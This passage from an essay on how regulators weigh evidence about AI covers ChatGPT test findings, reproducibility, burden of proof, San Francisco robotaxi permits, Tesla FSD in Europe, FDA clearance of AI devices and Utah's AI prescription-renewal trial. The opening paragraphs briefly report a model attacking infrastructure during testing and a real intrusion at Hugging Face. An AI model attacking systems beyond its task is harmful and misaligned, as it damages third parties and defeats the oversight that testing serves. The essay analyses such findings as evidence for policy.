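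For a regulator deciding whether ChatGPT may stay on sale, this is a proper rebuttal on the merits, because it identifies a specific difference between the test and the product and estimates how much that difference matters. However, the estimate comes from the developer, and "can fall" describes a favourable case. The regulator also has to weigh a hundredfold reduction against the scale of use. If a model attacked infrastructure in 1 of every 100 test runs and 1 of every 10,000 comparable tasks in the product, a million such tasks would still produce about 100 attacks.

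OpenAI's argument that the conditions were unrepresentative does not help a developer when the regulator is judging its internal testing. Hugging Face suffered a real intrusion under those conditions. The same finding can therefore deserve little weight in a decision about a product and a great deal in a decision about the laboratory that made it.

Tests can also make a model look safer than it is. Casper and colleagues cite a systematic study by Ren and others, which found that many benchmarks meant to measure harmlessness in practice reflected a model's general ability. A developer whose model scores well on such a benchmark may have shown mainly that the model is capable.

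### Results that nobody can reproduce

A finding is stronger when other people have replicated it, because a mistake in one laboratory's set-up is unlikely to recur in another's. By this standard, most public evidence about AI is weak. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), which put public test results into a common format, found that nearly all of them lack the information needed to rerun the test. The gap is widest in developers' reports on their own models. Few results come from more than one source, and when they do, the sources frequently disagree. The missing details are often basic. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) gives the example of a study that nobody can replicate because it omits the model version, exact prompts and settings.

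An official who set aside every finding that has not been reproduced would have almost no evidence left, including evidence that any system is safe. Officials therefore tend to demand reproducibility selectively, and it is worth checking whether they demand it of the developer as well as the developer's critics. Failed attempts to repeat a result are evidence against it, but a result that nobody has tried to repeat is only unconfirmed. Incidents can rarely be repeated, and repeating the one in July would be undesirable.

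Laboratories also sometimes have a good reason for secrecy, because publishing every jailbreak they found would help people misuse the model. They could still show the prompts to the regulator in private. A regulator with the power to demand the prompts, such as the EU's AI Office, has weak grounds for objecting that the finding is impossible to check.

### How much proof to ask for

An official who would rather not act can cite any of these faults. Casper and colleagues argue that demanding strong evidence before any regulation can make good evidence less likely to appear. They note that companies choose what to disclose and employ or fund many of the researchers, and that easily measured harms attract more study than others. Regulators who act only on what existing research has established will therefore systematically neglect some risks, however good the individual studies are.

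They add that some systems fail without much warning. The space shuttle *Challenger* completed nine flights before it broke apart in 1986. Such a record is less reassuring than it looks, because a vehicle that fails on one flight in ten would still complete nine in a row about 39% of the time.

Casper and colleagues draw their historical examples from tobacco and fossil fuels. In 1965 a cancer doctor told the US Congress that it should not act on smoking without "reasonably positive evidence". In 1990 the physicist Fred Singer called the science of global warming "too uncertain to justify drastic action at this time". Casper and colleagues print these two statements next to a 2024 letter from members of Congress opposing a Californian AI bill, and invite readers to guess which is which. They also quote S. J. Green, a former head of research at British American Tobacco, who had helped the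 company play down the risks of smoking and later described the demand for scientific proof as "a formula for inaction and delay".

The resemblance is uncomfortable, but it is weaker evidence than it seems. The comparison uses cases in which the warnings turned out to be right, and a fair count would include warnings that came to nothing. The evidence also differs. By 1965 the US Surgeon General had already concluded that smoking causes lung cancer in men, so the tobacco industry was asking officials to discount existing findings, whereas many opponents of early AI regulation say that the findings do not exist yet.

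Defenders of evidence-based AI policy have a reasonable case. A rule that restricts what developers may build is costly and hard to reverse, and if officials misjudge the risk, it may suppress useful products without preventing any harm. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, the Princeton researchers who wrote *AI Snake Oil*, argue that there is no past data to calibrate estimates of the most extreme risk. The investor Martin Casado wants regulators to wait until they understand the marginal risk, the danger AI adds beyond what people can already do with existing computer systems. In 2024 seventeen researchers argued in *A Path for Science- and Evidence-Based AI Policy* that "highly committal" policies should meet a high standard of evidence. The same year California's governor, Gavin Newsom, appealed to empirical evidence when he vetoed SB 1047, a bill on the safety of advanced models.

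Casper and colleagues object that five of the article's seventeen authors had company ties that it did not disclose. That is a fair reason to examine the argument more closely. But the authors' interests matter less here than a developer's do when it reports its own test scores, because anyone can check an argument from its premises, while readers of a test result have to trust whoever ran the test.

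*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) calls the underlying problem the evidence dilemma, since early action may prove useless or unnecessary, while waiting may leave society exposed. The two camps are closer on this problem than their language suggests. Casper and colleagues distinguish *substantive* regulation, which limits what developers can do with their systems, from *process* regulation, which governs how they do it, for example by requiring them to register large models, assess risks and report incidents. They accept that limited understanding can be a legitimate reason to postpone substantive rules, but they think it is a reason to adopt process rules sooner, because those rules produce the missing evidence. The seventeen researchers also wanted a registry, incident reporting and monitoring.

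The remaining disagreement is about whether governments should require these measures. According to Casper and colleagues, the 2024 article gave regulators no particular role in any of them, while their own list of 15 goals would have governments require most of them. Critics reply that documentation is a burden and could lead to heavier rules later. Casper and colleagues answer that leading developers have already promised to do much of this work, and that heavier rules would follow only if the new information persuaded officials that they were needed. Their argument seems to me the stronger one on process rules, since anyone who wants decisions to rest on evidence has little reason to object to collecting it. It is much less useful to an official who must decide on a substantive restriction this month.

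### The burden of proof

A regulator has to know what happens if the evidence is inconclusive. Suppose a regulator tests 100 models, 80 of them safe and 20 unsafe, using a test that safe models pass 90% of the time and unsafe models pass 30% of the time. On average, 78 models pass, 6 of them unsafe, and 22 fail, 14 of them unsafe. The chance that a model is unsafe is therefore about 8% if it passed and about 64% if it failed.

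If the law lets the regulator block a model only when the regulator is 90% sure that the model is unsafe, the regulator can't block any, and all 20 unsafe models go on sale. If the law instead requires the developer to show with 95% certainty that a model is safe, no model qualifies, and all 80 safe models stay off the market. Officials in both cases weigh the same results correctly, but they make opposite errors because the law assigns the burden of proof differently.

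The burden of proof also determines who has a reason to seek more evidence. Under the second rule, a developer whose model has passed once will want another test, because after two independent passes the chance that the model is unsafe falls below 3%. About 65 safe models and 2 unsafe ones would then reach the market. Under the first rule, the developer is already selling its model and has nothing to gain from a second test, so the regulator must order it and perhaps pay for it.

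In *Affirmative safety*, Wasil, Clymer and colleagues (2024) propose requiring developers of high-risk AI to show that certain risks stay below limits that regulators set. They point to nuclear power, where a reactor's design must keep the expected frequency of core damage below once in 10,000 years. One of their illustrative limits for AI is a 1 in 100,000 risk that AI-enabled biological weapons cause a major global security threat.

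Such a limit may be as impossible for a safety finding to meet as the tobacco industry's standard was for a warning. Even for a simple fault triggered by a single prompt, a tester would need about 300,000 trials without a failure to be 95% confident that the rate was below 1 in 100,000, and the trials would have to resemble real use. Wasil and colleagues would therefore also accept evidence about a model's internal workings and its training, though they conceded in 2024 that research on internal workings had not yet produced anything that could meaningfully strengthen a developer's case. A regulator could loosen the limit and openly accept more risk, or keep it and accept delays for safe systems.

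A developer that must prove its model safe also has the strongest motive to report only its favorable results. If developers get five tries at each of the two passes and can report the best one, about 14 of the 20 unsafe models will get both. A regulator that relies on developers to prove safety therefore needs to know about every attempt, including failed ones.

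## Findings the rules leave out: robotaxis and medical devices

The law can determine which evidence officials must consider, as well as who has to prove what. On 10 August 2023 the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), which regulates rides for hire, allowed two companies to run driverless taxis throughout San Francisco at any hour. The city's fire and transport officials had told the commission that the cars were blocking buses and obstructing emergency crews. The commission agreed that this was hazardous, but its test for granting permission did not include how the cars had performed on the street, so the reports were unlikely to change the result.

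### The San Francisco permits

In California, the Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) judges whether a driverless car can operate safely on public roads, and the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) decides whether a company may carry passengers in it. The main record of the decision on Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, is the CPUC's *Resolution TL-19145* (2023). Cruise could already charge for driverless rides in part of San Francisco between 10 pm and 6 am. In December 2022 it applied to do so throughout the city, at all hours and at up to 35 miles an hour.

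Under rules the commission had adopted in 2020, Cruise needed a DMV permit and a Passenger Safety Plan. The plan had to explain, among other things, how passengers would find the right car, how they would reach staff during a ride, and how the company would deal with hostile people in or near the vehicle. Commission staff checked that the plan was complete and its methods reasonable. The rules set no minimum standard for past performance. The commission had declined to set targets for a young industry, preferring to collect data and reconsider later.

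San Francisco's two transport agencies and its disability office protested in January 2023. Between 29 May and 31 December 2022, 911 callers had reported 92 unplanned stops by driverless cars, a large majority of them Cruise cars. Some of the stops had blocked buses or light rail trains. Cruise cars had also obstructed a fire department vehicle on its way to an emergency, run over a fire hose and driven into an emergency scene. The city asked the commission to keep the cars out of downtown and off the streets at peak hours, to let the fleet grow only in steps, and to publish data on the cars' readiness before any expansion.

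At a hearing three days before the vote, the fire chief, Jeanine Nicholson, cited 55 written reports of robotaxis interfering with emergency responses, according to Transport Topics' *San Francisco Approves Waymo, Cruise Operation 24/7*. The Los Angeles Times (2023) reported that the reports covered a year and a half, with most from the last several months.

Commission staff ruled that the city's protest was improper, because a protest may not reopen an earlier order or rest purely on policy objections, and treated it as a comment instead. The commission then discussed it at some length and formally found that unplanned stops and improper interactions with first responders create hazards for passengers and the public. It set no limits on hours, area or fleet size. It wrote that the additional incidents were "anecdotes" that "do not represent a sufficiently robust set of facts" to alter its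 conclusions, and it invited the city to help design better reporting rules.

*Driverless taxis get the green light in San Francisco* (Carey, 2023) reports that the commissioners voted three to one in favour and that San Francisco's own mayor, London Breed, welcomed the result. On the same day, the CPUC's *Resolution TL-19144* (2023) gave the equivalent permit to Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet. The city's transport agency, SFMTA, had complained that the draft of that resolution contained no conditions addressing concerns the city and the commission shared.

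### How the commission weighed the reports

The city had also calculated that Cruise's cars were in injury crashes much more often than average human drivers. The commission addressed the substance of this claim, noting that the data covered six months and about 790,000 miles and that the city appeared to be relying on four crashes. A safety driver was aboard in three of them, another road user had run into the back of the Cruise car in three, and none of the reports established fault. The commission also objected that the city had compared busy San Francisco streets with a national average. These are good objections. Four crashes in 790,000 miles is about 5 per million miles, but four could plausibly have occurred by chance at any true rate from 1.4 to 13 per million.

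The commission was less strict with evidence in Cruise's favour. It was "encouraged" that Cruise had reported only five collisions under its existing permit, none with injuries. That record came from a service confined to part of the city at night, and the commission did not state how many miles the service had covered. It also wrote that no reported incident had caused bodily harm. However, an appendix to the same resolution describes a crash in June 2022 after which people in a driverless Cruise car and the other vehicle received treatment for allegedly minor injuries. The statement may have referred only to rides under one permit, but the commission did not explain the discrepancy.

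The commission's answer to the emergency reports is the weakest part of its resolution. Like most incident reports, these could not establish a rate, but the commission had already accepted that the problem existed, and it did not need a precise rate to justify, for example, requiring companies to report every unplanned stop. It also faulted the city for lacking figures that the companies were best placed to supply and that it had not made them produce. The city had complained that companies did not have to report unplanned stops and that the public saw only redacted versions of their quarterly data. The commission itself acknowledged that its reporting rules might not give it enough information to evaluate safety problems as they emerged.

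The commission nevertheless had a serious defence. The DMV has authority over the technical safety of driverless cars and had already approved Cruise's for the whole city at all hours. If the CPUC had imposed its own view, two agencies would have judged the same technology by different standards, and a company that had satisfied the specialist agency could have been refused by the other. Cruise had also met the published requirements, and adding new ones after seeing an application is unfair to the applicant. A formal rulemaking lets every company and city comment, and the commission had already begun one on data reporting in May 2023. The physical harm on record was slight. KSL's *San Francisco 'robotaxi' service by autonomous vehicles gets greenlight for 24/7 operations* cites Cruise's claim of 3 million driverless miles without a death or life-threatening injury, though this is weak evidence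 about deaths because American drivers average fewer than two per 100 million miles. The commission could also suspend or revoke the permit if serious problems arose.

But the commission had written the 2020 rules itself. It described its mandate to promote safety as broad, and cited a statute allowing it to do whatever is "necessary and convenient" in supervising passenger carriers. It had also chosen to vote on the application, which staff might have settled alone, because the application raised policy concerns. The rules therefore excluded the city's reports only in that they did not require anyone to act on them. As far as the resolution shows, no statute prohibited the commission from adding its own condition, such as a duty to report stops.

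The commission therefore needed some other reason for giving the reports no effect. It had received 39 supportive responses, several from organisations for blind and disabled people, and could have argued that better transport for them outweighed some delay to buses and fire crews. The commission mentioned these benefits but based its approval on the completeness and reasonableness of Cruise's plan. The plan would have been just as complete with 900 reported stops instead of 92, so it is hard to see what number would have led the commission to refuse.

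The commission was at least open about refusing to add conditions. It published the city's numbers and its reasons for setting them aside, so readers can see that it applied a stricter standard to the city's small sample than to the other side's.

### The suspension of Cruise

In October 2023, the DMV suspended Cruise's operating permit after one of its cars struck a pedestrian in San Francisco, pinned her underneath and dragged her 20 feet, Smart Cities Dive reported. A human driver had hit the woman first and thrown her into the robotaxi's path. The DMV said that the cars were not safe for public operation and that Cruise had misrepresented information about their safety. Under the CPUC's rules, losing the DMV permit automatically suspended the taxi service too.

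The city's reports concerned stalled cars and obstructed emergency crews, and would have been little help in predicting that a car would drag someone it had hit, so the collision doesn't prove that the commission had misjudged them. The suspension supports part of the commission's defence, since the agency responsible for vehicle safety did act within eleven weeks of the vote, but it did so after a serious injury. The commission had written in August that minor incidents and near misses might be important leading indicators, useful for "taking action before serious incidents occur".

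General Motors stopped funding Cruise's robotaxi business in December 2024, while Waymo kept growing under the same kind of review. Waymo had applied to expand to Los Angeles and the San Francisco Peninsula, and the CPUC suspended the application for 120 days for further review. Only days later, on 1 March 2024, commission staff approved it on the basis of an updated Passenger Safety Plan, despite protests from two local governments, two transport agencies and a taxi workers' group (CPUC, 2024). Axios' *Waymo receives approval to operate on San Francisco freeways* (2024) quotes a county supervisor who felt "confused and a bit suspicious" at how quickly the commission's position changed.

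Nobody protested when Waymo applied in 2025 to add San José and other areas (CPUC, 2025). Local officials may have come to trust the cars, or they may have learned that objections about performance fell outside the test. A 2024 state law did change traffic enforcement by allowing police, from July 2026, to issue a notice of noncompliance to the manufacturer when a driverless car breaks a traffic law.

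### Tesla's driver assistance in Europe

In 2026, European officials considered a comparable product under a procedure that did include driving data. Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised) performs several driving tasks at once, but the driver remains responsible and must keep watching the road. On 10 April 2026, the Dutch vehicle authority, the RDW, provisionally approved it for the Netherlands. This approval started an EU procedure for new technologies, according to the Finnish transport agency Traficom (2026).

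*Explanation of the type approval of FSD Supervised*, which the Dutch vehicle authority RDW published after questions in parliament in June, describes more than 18 months of assessment. RDW staff made over 1,000 test runs on tracks and public roads. They also used data from 1.8 million kilometres driven with the system in Europe, and compared test vehicles that had it with recent Teslas that did not. Since most of these data came from Tesla, the RDW checked how the company had collected them and had its own data experts review the statistics. It concluded that the system was at least as safe as other driver assistance systems. After approval, the RDW required monthly safety reports instead of yearly ones.

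These checks justify giving Tesla's figures more weight, but the RDW did not publish the underlying data, citing commercial confidentiality. Its comparison between test vehicles and ordinary Teslas could also favour the new system if trained testers drove the test vehicles. The RDW later reported that nearly 40,000 cars had covered about 24 million kilometres in the Netherlands "without any relevant incidents", but did not define a relevant incident. Even if the phrase covers every fatal crash, 24 million kilometres without one is weak evidence about deaths, because the safest countries have only a few per billion kilometres.

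The RDW declined to treat American experience as directly comparable because the US and EU versions run different software, according to EVXL's *Tesla FSD Supervised Clears the Netherlands* (2026). That objection applies equally to American findings for and against Tesla, and it is only partial, since the same company developed both versions.

The European Transport Safety Council (ETSC), a Brussels road safety organisation, wrote to the RDW six days after the approval. In *Questions on RDW’s Approval of Tesla FSD Supervised* (2026), ETSC objected that the system appeared to go beyond what even forthcoming international rules provided for. It also questioned the RDW's statement that using the system "correctly" benefits road safety. The word "correctly" matters because a system can be safe with an attentive driver and still make drivers less attentive. The RDW would reply that the car continuously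 monitors the driver, issues warnings and can temporarily disable the system.

Other governments have reached different views on the same approval. Nearly a dozen countries had followed the Dutch by late November, according to Faisal (2026) in *EU May Finally Vote on Tesla's Assisted-Driving System on December 15*. Finland's agency chose in June to examine the system's safety in Finnish conditions first. Approval across the EU requires a vote by member states, but the responsible committee set aside just 25 minutes for the subject on 6 October, with no vote, according to Loupia (2026) in *Tesla repousse encore l’arrivée de son FSD dans l’Union européenne*. Speed was among the concerns. The European Commission has confirmed that Tesla must make safety-relevant changes before the system can be approved across the EU, according to Jakobi in *Tesla Assisted Driving*. A vote is possible on 15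 December, according to ETSC's *Q&A* (2026).

Some of these governments may be giving the RDW's tests too little weight, or the RDW may have given too little weight to the problems that Tesla now has to fix. An outsider can't tell which without the data. But the disagreement is about how the cars perform, which the CPUC left to another agency.

### Clearance by equivalence

Most American medical devices that use AI reach the market through a comparison with an older device. According to guidance from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), a company must notify the agency at least 90 days before it starts selling, in a submission called a 510(k) after the relevant section of the law. The company names a *predicate*, an earlier device legally on sale, and argues that its own is "substantially equivalent".

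FDA reviewers first check that the new device has the same intended use as the predicate. They then compare the two devices' technological characteristics, and if these are the same, the new device is equivalent. If they differ significantly, the reviewers ask whether the difference raises different questions of safety and effectiveness, and the new device is not equivalent if it does. Otherwise, the company has to submit information showing that the device is as safe and effective as the predicate. The agency may ask for clinical data if it considers them necessary, but the law does not always require them.

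A device that passes the comparison with its predicate receives clearance and enters the same risk class. One that fails goes into the highest class and normally needs either premarket approval or reclassification. Premarket approval requires the company to show that the device is safe and effective without relying on a comparison.

*Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* (Lin, Jain and colleagues, 2025) examined 691 AI devices that the FDA had authorised by July 2023. Of these, 668 (96.7%) came through the 510(k) route and only three through premarket approval. The public summaries for six devices reported data from a randomised trial, and three reported patient outcomes. Almost half of the summaries didn't mention a study design.

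More recent figures are no higher. In December 2025 the FDA's list contained 1,357 AI devices. Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, could link 34 of them to registered trials. Radiology accounted for 1,059 of the devices and three of the trials. Both counts probably understate what the FDA knows, because reviewers see more than the public summaries contain, and Abulibdeh and colleagues looked for registrations mainly through links on the FDA's pages. Survival is also the wrong measure for some products, such as a program that measures the volume of a brain structure, for which an accuracy test is more useful.

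The lawyer Shapiro, in *Substantial Equivalence Premarket Review*, defends the route as the right one for most devices. It handles about 98% of devices that need review before sale, and it requires a new product to be at least as safe and effective as one already in use, called the predicate. This is sensible because years of experience with a predicate are evidence about a close copy and give the FDA a well-founded Bayesian prior. If every small improvement needed a clinical trial, some patients would have to keep using the older, worse version in the meantime.

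The argument is less convincing for AI, because two programs with the same intended use may have learned from different patients and make different mistakes. Small losses can also build up when each device serves as the predicate for the next. If the first program detects 90% of cancers and each successor detects one percentage point less, the tenth successor will detect 80%. The law does not permit such a decline, but a small study might not reveal it. Among the devices for which Lin and colleagues found a sample size, the median was 300. Even if all 300 patients had cancer, a measured detection rate of 90% would have a margin of error of about 3.4 percentage points either way.

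### The recall study

In *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (2025), Lee, Kramer and colleagues examined whether missing clinical evidence was linked to later recalls. In November 2024 they matched all 950 AI devices then on the FDA's list with the agency's recall database. Using the FDA's summaries, they sorted the devices into those with no reported clinical validation, those tested on existing patient data and those tested in a prospective trial, which follows patients from the start.

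Sixty devices (6.3%) accounted for 182 recalls. Errors in diagnosis or measurement caused 109 of them. Of the 182 recalls, 43% came within a year of clearance, about twice the share reported for 510(k) devices in general. After adjusting for the type of company, the medical specialty and whether clearance came before 2020, Lee and colleagues found that the odds of a recall were 2.8 times as high for devices without reported validation as for devices with it (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 4.7). If companies recalled 4% of devices with reported validation, that ratio would mean they recalled about 10% of devices without it (interval roughly 6% to 16%).

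This is reasonable evidence of an association, but weaker evidence that trials would have prevented the recalls. Publicly traded companies made 53% of the devices and accounted for 92% of the recalls. These companies may have rushed products to market, as Lee and colleagues suggest, or they may sell more units and so learn of more faults. The FDA's list also includes whole machines that contain some AI. Lin and colleagues describe recalls over low battery life, a probe handle that might crack and lubricating grease that could leave marks on head scans, none of which a trial of an algorithm would catch. If makers of large scanners seldom publish clinical studies and often have hardware faults, some of the association is unrelated to untested AI. Lee and colleagues also relied on public summaries and had little follow-up for devices cleared after 2022.

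On 1 April 2026 the FDA rejected a petition from the AI company Harrison.ai to let makers of four types of radiology software skip the 510(k) under certain conditions. The agency said that an earlier clearance doesn't show that a manufacturer will develop its next device well, according to Carey's *FDA strikes down radiology AI 510(k) exemption arguments*. Over several years it had put every submission in one category of this software on hold, each time partly because of problems with performance tests or their results, even though many of the companies already had a clearance for a similar product. The FDA also rejected the argument that radiologists would notice errors, because a doctor reading a mammogram often can't tell a false alarm from a cancer without a biopsy.

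The refusal is good evidence that 510(k) reviewers examine performance and sometimes find it inadequate. It also shows that the FDA would not infer from the clearance of a company's first product that its second was sound, although it does let a company rely partly on a predicate that a competitor may have made. These positions are compatible because someone still reviews the new device under the 510(k) route.

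The FDA may take a stricter approach to devices built on generative AI, the technology behind chatbots. In a discussion paper of 18 August, the FDA (2026) asked for public comments by 19 October on how to assess these devices before and after sale. One idea, according to PYMNTS's *FDA Weighs Clinician-Style Tests for Generative AI Medical Devices* (2026), is to require some devices to demonstrate competence in their clinical tasks, much as clinicians must. The discussion paper is not binding, and the statutory test of equivalence remains in place.

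### Evidence that nobody had to produce

Clearing a device without a clinical trial is not in itself discounting, because there is no finding to discount. A reviewer also should not treat the missing trial as evidence against the device. If the law rarely requires trials, both good and bad devices will arrive without them, so the likelihood ratio of a missing trial is close to 1. A hospital that took the clearance as proof that the device helps patients would make a separate mistake by reading more into the FDA's decision than its clearance standard supports.

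San Francisco's case was different because the findings existed and had reached the decision-makers. The same is now true of the recall study, which covers unvalidated devices as a class. The FDA can respond at least partly without new legislation, because the law already lets it ask for clinical data when a device's technology differs from its predicate's. The agency would need a reason to accept the study without changing its practice.

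The FDA could have a good reason not to require validation. Suppose the whole association were causal and validation lowered the recall rate from 10% to 4%. The FDA would have to require about 100 studies to prevent six recalls, and many recalls concern faults that hurt nobody. Officials could reasonably decide that delaying the other 94 devices would do patients more harm. They could also argue that hardware faults explain most of the difference. By making either argument, the FDA would give the finding its proper weight and let outsiders check its reasoning. Soon after the study appeared, a spokesperson for the FDA's parent department told Healthcare Brew (2025) only that the department "is not able to confirm" the numbers and remained committed to safe devices.

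## Expert advice without a vote: AI prescription renewals in Utah

In Utah, doctors who objected to an AI program that renews prescriptions could only advise the state. No rule limited what the state could consider, unlike in San Francisco, where the permit rules did not require anyone to act on a danger that officials raised. On 20 April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of Utah's medical licensing board asked state officials to suspend the program immediately, and the officials refused the next day.

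### The waiver and the agreement

Utah's legislature created the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy in 2024, inside the state's Department of Commerce, and gave it the power to waive rules for AI trials. According to the office's *Frequently Asked Questions*, a waiver is mainly meant to gather evidence about whether a rule needs updating. The head of the agency that enforces the rule must also sign the waiver. For medicine, that agency is the Division of Professional Licensing. A trial can last 12 months, with up to two extensions of the same length, and the office can end it at any time for any reason.

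The medical licensing board advises the Division but does not sign waivers. The Department of Commerce said state law did not require it to consult the board, according to *Utah dismisses medical board call to halt its pioneering AI prescription program*, a report by the Utah public radio station KUER.

The office's first waiver for a clinical use of AI went to Doctronic, which has offered an AI health assistant since 2023. The parties signed on 23 and 24 October 2025, and the state announced the trial on 6 January 2026. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) sets out the terms. The Division promised not to take action for unlicensed practice when Doctronic's AI renews a prescription, or against the physician named on the renewal. Patients kept their right to sue. The state's conditions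 mattered more because the FDA had signalled that it did not plan to intervene, according to the Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026).

To renew a prescription, a patient proves their identity and photographs the label or pill bottle. The program looks for a more recent prescription, then asks about side effects, other medicines, allergies, changes in health and overdue laboratory tests. It either renews the drug for 30, 60 or 90 days or refers the case to a physician. It can't start a new drug, change a treatment plan or handle controlled substances. *Utah’s Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026) counts 192 drugs that the program can renew, for conditions such as high blood pressure, diabetes and depression. They also include the blood thinners apixaban and rivaroxaban, which can cause dangerous bleeding.

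The agreement set out three phases of review by physicians who work for Doctronic:

| Phase | Patients | Physician review |
|---|---|---|
| One | First 250 | Every renewal, before it reaches the pharmacy |
| Two | Next 1,000 | Every decision, afterwards |
| Three | All later patients | A monthly sample of 5–10% of renewals |

It named several measures of performance, including how often physicians agreed with the AI, but gave no figure that the program had to reach. Doctronic also promised to share the results with the state medical board.

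Doctronic's main evidence was a study of 500 urgent-care video visits, in which the AI's leading diagnosis matched the clinician's in 81% of cases and its treatment plan in 99.2%. Both of the company's founders co-wrote it. The study also tested a different task from renewing prescriptions. Urgent care deals mostly with new complaints, while a renewal depends on whether a drug the patient already takes is still suitable. The study was a reasonable basis for a supervised trial, but it could not show that the program was safe without supervision.

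### The letter and the refusal

The board learned of the trial only after it had gone live. Zach Boyd, the AI office's director, attended the board's March meeting. Several members objected that the company was renewing prescriptions without seeing the patient, and some questioned particular drugs. KUER reported that the chair, Alan Smith, feared that nothing would happen "until we have some deaths".

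In the letter that followed, from eight physicians and three physician assistants, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) argued that every renewal requires a clinician to reassess the patient, adjust the dose if necessary, look for side effects and interactions, and confirm that the drug still works. Without this review, patients could spend months or years on outdated treatment.

In the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026), the heads of the licensing division and the AI office jointly replied that the AI had to make nearly all the same checks, that it had to refer complex cases, and that patients still had to see a physician at regular intervals. This was relevant, but it described the program's design and could not show how well the program made the checks. The comparison with ordinary practice probably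 helps the state more. Doctronic's proposal pointed out that clinicians often renew prescriptions without any contact with the patient, so the board was comparing the AI with the care patients ought to get.

The board also complained that the state had gone ahead without consulting it, and wrote that people with medical backgrounds must review every proposal before launch. Officials replied that several medical professionals had reviewed this one rigorously and suggested many changes, and that the state had adopted a large number of them. That answers any suggestion that no doctor had looked at the plan, but it doesn't explain why the state left out the board. In their letter, officials didn't name the reviewers or give their overall conclusions.

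The board gave no evidence for its accusation that "AI or other financial motivations" had overridden patient safety, and officials denied that the state had any interest in a company's finances. The AI office has a duty to foster innovation as well as to protect the public, which gives it a reason, though not a financial one, to want its trials to succeed.

On suspension, officials relied on the physician review in phase one. They wrote that it ensured the program was "already operating safely at the standard of care", and that the office could change or cancel the trial if it missed its safety benchmarks. The board's letter had not mentioned the review, although officials said Boyd had explained it in March. This omission gives some support to the department's comment to KUER that the board's concerns appeared to be "rooted in misperceptions".

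Officials added in a footnote that the board should have agreed on its letter in a public meeting. They may have been right about the procedure, but that did not affect whether the medical arguments were sound. They also invited the board to examine the trial's data, comment on future proposals and suggest specialists who could help.

### Agreement between the AI and its reviewers

In May the state published results from the first five months. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases and that the reviewing physician agreed with 91% of those recommendations. In the other 9% the physician wanted more information, and a second physician reviewed the case. Either the first or the second physician found the renewal appropriate in 97% of cases.

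Out of 1,000 requests, the AI would therefore recommend 720 renewals. The first physician would question about 65 of them, and about 22 would satisfy neither physician. In phase two, all 720 would go to a pharmacy before a physician looked at them.

The 97% figure somewhat overstates agreement. The second physician saw only the cases that the first had questioned, so the extra review could raise the agreement rate but never lower it. A second physician would probably have questioned some of the other 655 recommendations too. The AI office's slides for the board, the State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, included a better comparison, reporting that clinicians agreed with the AI as often as they agreed with each other. If so, much of the 9% may be ordinary disagreement between doctors.

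The reviewers thought the AI was overly cautious in 31% of the cases it referred to a physician instead of renewing. Such mistakes take up patients' time but are unlikely to harm many of them. Doctronic's co-founder Adam Oskowitz said the company could tune the system to approve more renewals. A retuned system would need to be tested again, because the first results may have been good partly because the original system sent doubtful cases to a physician.

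All these results came from Doctronic's own physicians, who judged the renewals on information that the AI had gathered. If the AI failed to ask about a symptom, the physician might not have known about it. The state has since started an independent review, which could check for such omissions if the reviewers have access to other medical records.

The American College of Physicians (2026), which represents 163,000 doctors and medical students, made a broader objection in a letter to the board on 25 June. It wrote that agreement rates alone can't establish that the AI is safe to use independently, and that evaluators should also check whether it misses clinically significant problems. The arithmetic supports this. If the AI made a dangerous mistake in 1 of every 500 renewals, there would be a 61% chance of seeing none in 250 renewals, and even one would barely affect the agreement rate. A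 high rate is therefore weak evidence about rare, serious mistakes, though it is good evidence that the AI doesn't make frequent, obvious ones.

The lack of reported harm is even weaker evidence about the later phases. In spring 2026, the AI office wrote on its page about the *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* that neither Doctronic nor the public had reported a serious safety incident. But physicians had authorised every renewal, so the record shows how the AI and the physicians performed together.

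According to the same page, a third-party red-team report identified potential vulnerabilities when people deliberately try to misuse the system. The office responded that the trial's safeguards substantially limit the likelihood of harm to typical users, and that hard stops prevent the system from dispensing controlled substances. That response is relevant to honest patients, who have no reason to attack the system, but much less so to the dishonest users the report was about. Physicians will also stop reading each request in advance when phase one ends, which will remove one protection.

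Public Citizen (2026), a consumer advocacy group, challenged the state's reliance on physicians in a letter of 13 May supporting suspension. It warned that doctors under pressure to work quickly may approve whatever an AI recommends. If this happened in Utah, it would weaken the protection in phase one and inflate the agreement rate. Public Citizen cited general research on automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine too much, but no evidence from the trial. The physicians questioned 9% of the recommended renewals, so they were not approving everything automatically, though they could still have been too lenient.

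Public Citizen thought the AI office should defer to the board on medical practice and stop the trial. The American College of Physicians acknowledged that physicians were reviewing the renewals, and urged the board to oppose any move to autonomous renewals until there was independent evidence that they were safe. The College's request fits the evidence better, because the results so far raise more doubts about the later phases than about phase one. But the board could only advise on that move, which the AI office and the Division controlled.

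### Whether Utah discounted the advice

The first of the four checks is whether the finding reached officials, and the answer differs between the two decisions. When officials signed the agreement in October 2025, they did not have the board's views because they had not asked for them. By April they had heard the board's arguments in person and received them in writing. Officials could therefore have discounted the board's advice only in the later decision, though in the earlier one they may have failed to look for evidence.

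Officials answered the letter in more detail than regulators often do. Their main omission was a specific standard for moving to the later phases. They wrote that the AI must demonstrate consistent safety before it can leave phase one, but gave no rate of agreement or error that would count as safe. The AI office answered a related concern more fully on 6 May in its *Policy Memorandum* (2026), which examined whether the program should have to see a patient's existing health record. The memorandum set out the advantages of access and compared them with the information that prescribers elsewhere normally have. By June the office had told the board that it had improved the trial's requirements on health records.

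A favourable letter from the board would probably not have changed the April decision, since the trial continued despite an unfavourable one. Officials also refused quickly, which suggests that they had already made up their minds. But they had heard the same arguments a month earlier, and someone who gave the letter full weight could still have decided that phase one was safe enough to continue.

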